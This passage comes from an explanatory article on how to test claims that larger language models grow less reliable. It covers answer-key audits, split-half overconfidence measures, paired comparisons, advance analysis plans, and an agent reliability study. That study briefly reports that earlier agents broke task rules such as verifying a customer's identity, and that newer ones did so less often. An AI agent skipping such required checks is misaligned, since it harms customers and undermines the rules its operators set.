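| Larger, same shape | 95% | 70 | 0.10 | 95% | 84% | 11% |
| Larger, lower limit | 80% | 70 | 0.10 | 80% | 70% | 10% |
| Larger, flatter slope | 95% | 70 | 0.03 | 82% | 61% | 34% |

All three larger models are much better overall, but the one with the lower limit on accuracy fails more often than the small model on very easy questions. Users would find that kind of decline the hardest to anticipate. For the model with the flatter slope, difficulty predicts errors less well. The model that differs only in its midpoint improves without either problem.

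For multiple-choice questions, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets the floor at 1 divided by the number of options. It also fits curves against the logarithm of model size instead of ability, which shows directly how success changes as models grow. Estimating the floor from the data is less safe. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) warns that such estimates are usually poorly determined and that models differ in how they guess.

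Faulty answer keys can lower the upper limit too. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) fits a curve to each question across many models. Questions with wrong keys formed a distinct group with low upper limits, because even the strongest models were marked wrong on them, while hard but correctly keyed questions had limits near 100%. One mislabelled question had a limit of 73%, too high to stand out, but a second check caught it by its inverted pattern of right and wrong answers. An ambiguous question can also have a low limit, so people should check the suspect questions before fitting curves to the models.

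Some data can't support such a fit. It is hard to estimate the upper limit for a model that fails nearly everything, or the slope for one that rarely fails. The *Nature* study's geography benchmark has almost no easy questions, so it can't show how any model does on easy geography.

### 5. Measure ability and error on separate halves

If researchers use the same score to rank models and to calculate their overconfidence, luck makes low-ranked models seem more overconfident than they are and high-ranked models less so, as in the Dunning-Kruger graph. Suppose ten models each have a 70% chance of answering any question correctly and always state 80% confidence, so all ten are overconfident by ten points. On a test of 100 questions, the luckiest will score about 77% and the unluckiest about 63%, so they will seem overconfident by 3 and 17 points. If researchers instead rank the models on half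 of the questions and measure overconfidence on the other half, the top-ranked and bottom-ranked models will both be overconfident by about ten points on average.

Researchers who judge a question's difficulty by how often models fail it should measure errors on separate data, a precaution McIntosh and colleagues took with students' puzzles. With the *Nature* data, researchers could rank the questions using seven of the 15 wordings and measure errors on the other eight. Any mistake in the answer key would affect both sets, so the key would still need an audit.

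Splitting helps little when a test is large. A model's score on 1,000 questions is typically off by only about one and a half points, and the *Nature* benchmarks have between 730 and 3,142 questions. Splitting matters more for short tests and for difficulty ratings from a few people. It doesn't remove the regression that makes better models look less overconfident on a fixed test, so a larger model that is more overconfident on the second half would be good evidence of decline.

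### 6. Audit the labels and the scorer for each model

Scoring errors are most harmful when they affect some models more than others. When Cacioli corrected a scoring program, one model's accuracy rose by 13 points and another's by 3.

For the *Nature* study, graders who don't know which model wrote an answer should check a random sample from every model, drawn separately from the answers marked correct, avoidant and incorrect. Researchers can use the errors they find to correct the totals. If 10% of the large model's 350 wrong answers were actually right, its total would fall to 315, only 15 more than the small model's. A sample of 200 answers estimates a 10% error rate only to within about four points, so small differences between models would remain uncertain.

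Researchers should also check the answer key, using the same questions for every model. Checking only the questions that one model failed would correct grading errors in that model's score but leave them in the other models' scores.

Graders should also sort avoidant replies into admissions of ignorance, ethical refusals and non-conforming output, and note which replies were cut off by a length limit. Sheng and Lu excluded cut-off answers because their scoring method would have counted these as wrong and created false flips.

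Sometimes a model fails to answer because of something outside the model. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, asked twelve models to extract details about 60 questions from a medical exam, and ran the task three times with each. GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 were perfect in two runs and produced nothing usable in the third. Kimi's failure came from its platform's limit on tool use. GPT-5.5 finished every run but got all the details right for only 26% of the questions. An average over all runs would hide the difference between these failures, and a single run of GLM-5.1 would have had a two-in-three chance of looking perfect.

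A real loss of reliability should remain after these corrections. In particular, the larger model should less often explicitly decline to answer questions that it would get wrong.

### 7. Treat related models and questions as groups

Two models that answer the same questions need a paired comparison. Suppose one gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and the other 630. If researchers treat these as separate samples, the difference of 3 percentage points has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so it could easily be chance. But suppose the second model gained 50 questions and lost 20. The standard error of the paired difference is

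√(gains + losses − (gains − losses)²/*N*) / *N*

which comes to about 0.8 points, and the improvement is clear.

Grouping usually has the opposite effect and makes results less certain, because fifteen wordings of one question provide less evidence than fifteen independent questions. Zhou and colleagues built the transforms benchmark's 730 questions from 73 tasks, with ten examples each. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that even when a model has no memory of earlier questions, success on one may predict success on another because both depend on some skill besides general ability. To allow for this, researchers can repeatedly draw whole tasks at random and see how much the trend varies.

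The same reasoning applies to model families, and the *Nature* study has only three. If size had no effect, all three would still trend in the predicted direction by chance one time in eight. With five families, that would happen one time in 32, so five is about the minimum for a convincing result. The analysis should also estimate the effects of size and shaping separately, because adding families doesn't help if developers always shape their largest models most.

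### 8. Fix the choices in advance, or report them all

A researcher could count non-conforming output as avoidant or wrong, or leave it out. They could also use the original concordance formula or the normalised one, weight benchmarks equally or by number of questions, and include or exclude the GPT models. These choices combine into 24 possible analyses, and a researcher who tries several may settle on the one with the most striking trend.

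A plan written before seeing the results prevents this. The plan should also state how large a difference would matter, because a very large test can make a trivial difference statistically significant. Servajean and Servajean set such limits. On one task, GPT-5's metacognitive efficiency was 0.09 higher than that of Mistral's model. The difference was statistically significant, but they judged it inconclusive in practice.

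Nobody can now write such a plan for the *Nature* data without knowing the published results. Researchers could use those data to develop the analysis and then test it on new models, or they could report all 24 results. A decline that appears in nearly all of them is more convincing than one that depends on a single formula, although adding unreasonable analyses can make a real decline seem to depend on the choice of analysis.

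Planning an analysis in advance also can't fix a faulty measure. Cacioli had registered hypotheses for three of the four models but still had to replace the planned measure of efficiency.

### An attempt to separate reliability from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, have made the broadest attempt so far to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, as AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks with several steps. Each agent made five attempts at each of 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves web research and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

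Twelve measures cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of the five attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1. An agent with a 60% chance on every task would score only 0.04 if *p* were known exactly, or about 0.23 on average with five attempts. Both have the same accuracy, but a user can learn what to expect only from the first. Robustness is accuracy under altered conditions, such as reworded instructions or tool failures, divided by normal accuracy.

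These reliability scores are not fully separate from accuracy. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task scores 0.64 for consistency, compared with 0.04 for one with a 60% chance, so greater ability can raise the score. The overall reliability score also includes the Brier score, which depends partly on accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but argue that current agents are far enough from perfect that separate measures are not redundant.

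Over 24 months of releases, they found that overall reliability improved slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke far fewer rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than earlier ones.

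Reliability therefore lagged behind accuracy but didn't decline overall. The strongest sign that size hurts reliability is that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between attempts. Test conditions could also contribute, because the researchers set the temperature to zero where they could but had to leave reasoning models at their default settings. The developers don't publish the sizes of these models, so the comparison uses product tiers instead.

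The study also shows how much faulty tasks can distort such results. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were more accurate and much better calibrated on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set, but not reliably more consistent. They tested only two benchmarks, with one agent program for each, so other tasks or programs could give different results.

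### Artifacts and tests

| Artifact | Direction in which it pushes | Test | Result that would count as real decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| New knowledge changes the mix of failures | Usually raises the wrong-answer share | Simulated learning and transition tables | More errors on newly attempted questions than a fixed threshold allows |
| Run-to-run variation | Adds flips in both directions | Repeated runs of each model | More correct-to-wrong flips than repeated runs produce |
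| Lower answering threshold | Reduces avoidance and adds wrong answers | Error rates at equal coverage, and scoring with a stated penalty | More errors at the same coverage, or a lower score under the stated penalty |
| Non-conforming output counted as avoidance | Makes small raw models look cautious | Separate grading of each kind of avoidance | Fewer plain admissions of ignorance on questions the model would get wrong |
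| Concordance formula that favours very weak models | Makes stronger models look less concordant | Success curves with separate slope, floor and upper limit | A flatter slope or a lower upper limit |
| Same score used for ability and error | Makes low scorers look more overconfident and high scorers less so | Separate halves of the data | More overconfidence in the larger model on the second half |
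| Faulty answer keys | Raise apparent overconfidence and make strong models look erratic | Blind check of the key | A decline that remains on sound questions |
| Scorer that makes more mistakes with some models | Either direction | Blind grading of a sample from each model | A decline that remains after correction |
| Related models and questions treated as independent | Makes chance trends look certain | Paired comparisons, and resampling of whole tasks and families | The same direction in at least five families, with shaping held constant |
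| Analysis chosen after seeing the results | Towards the result the researcher expects | Advance plan, or a report of all reasonable analyses | A decline in the planned analysis, or in nearly all reasonable ones |
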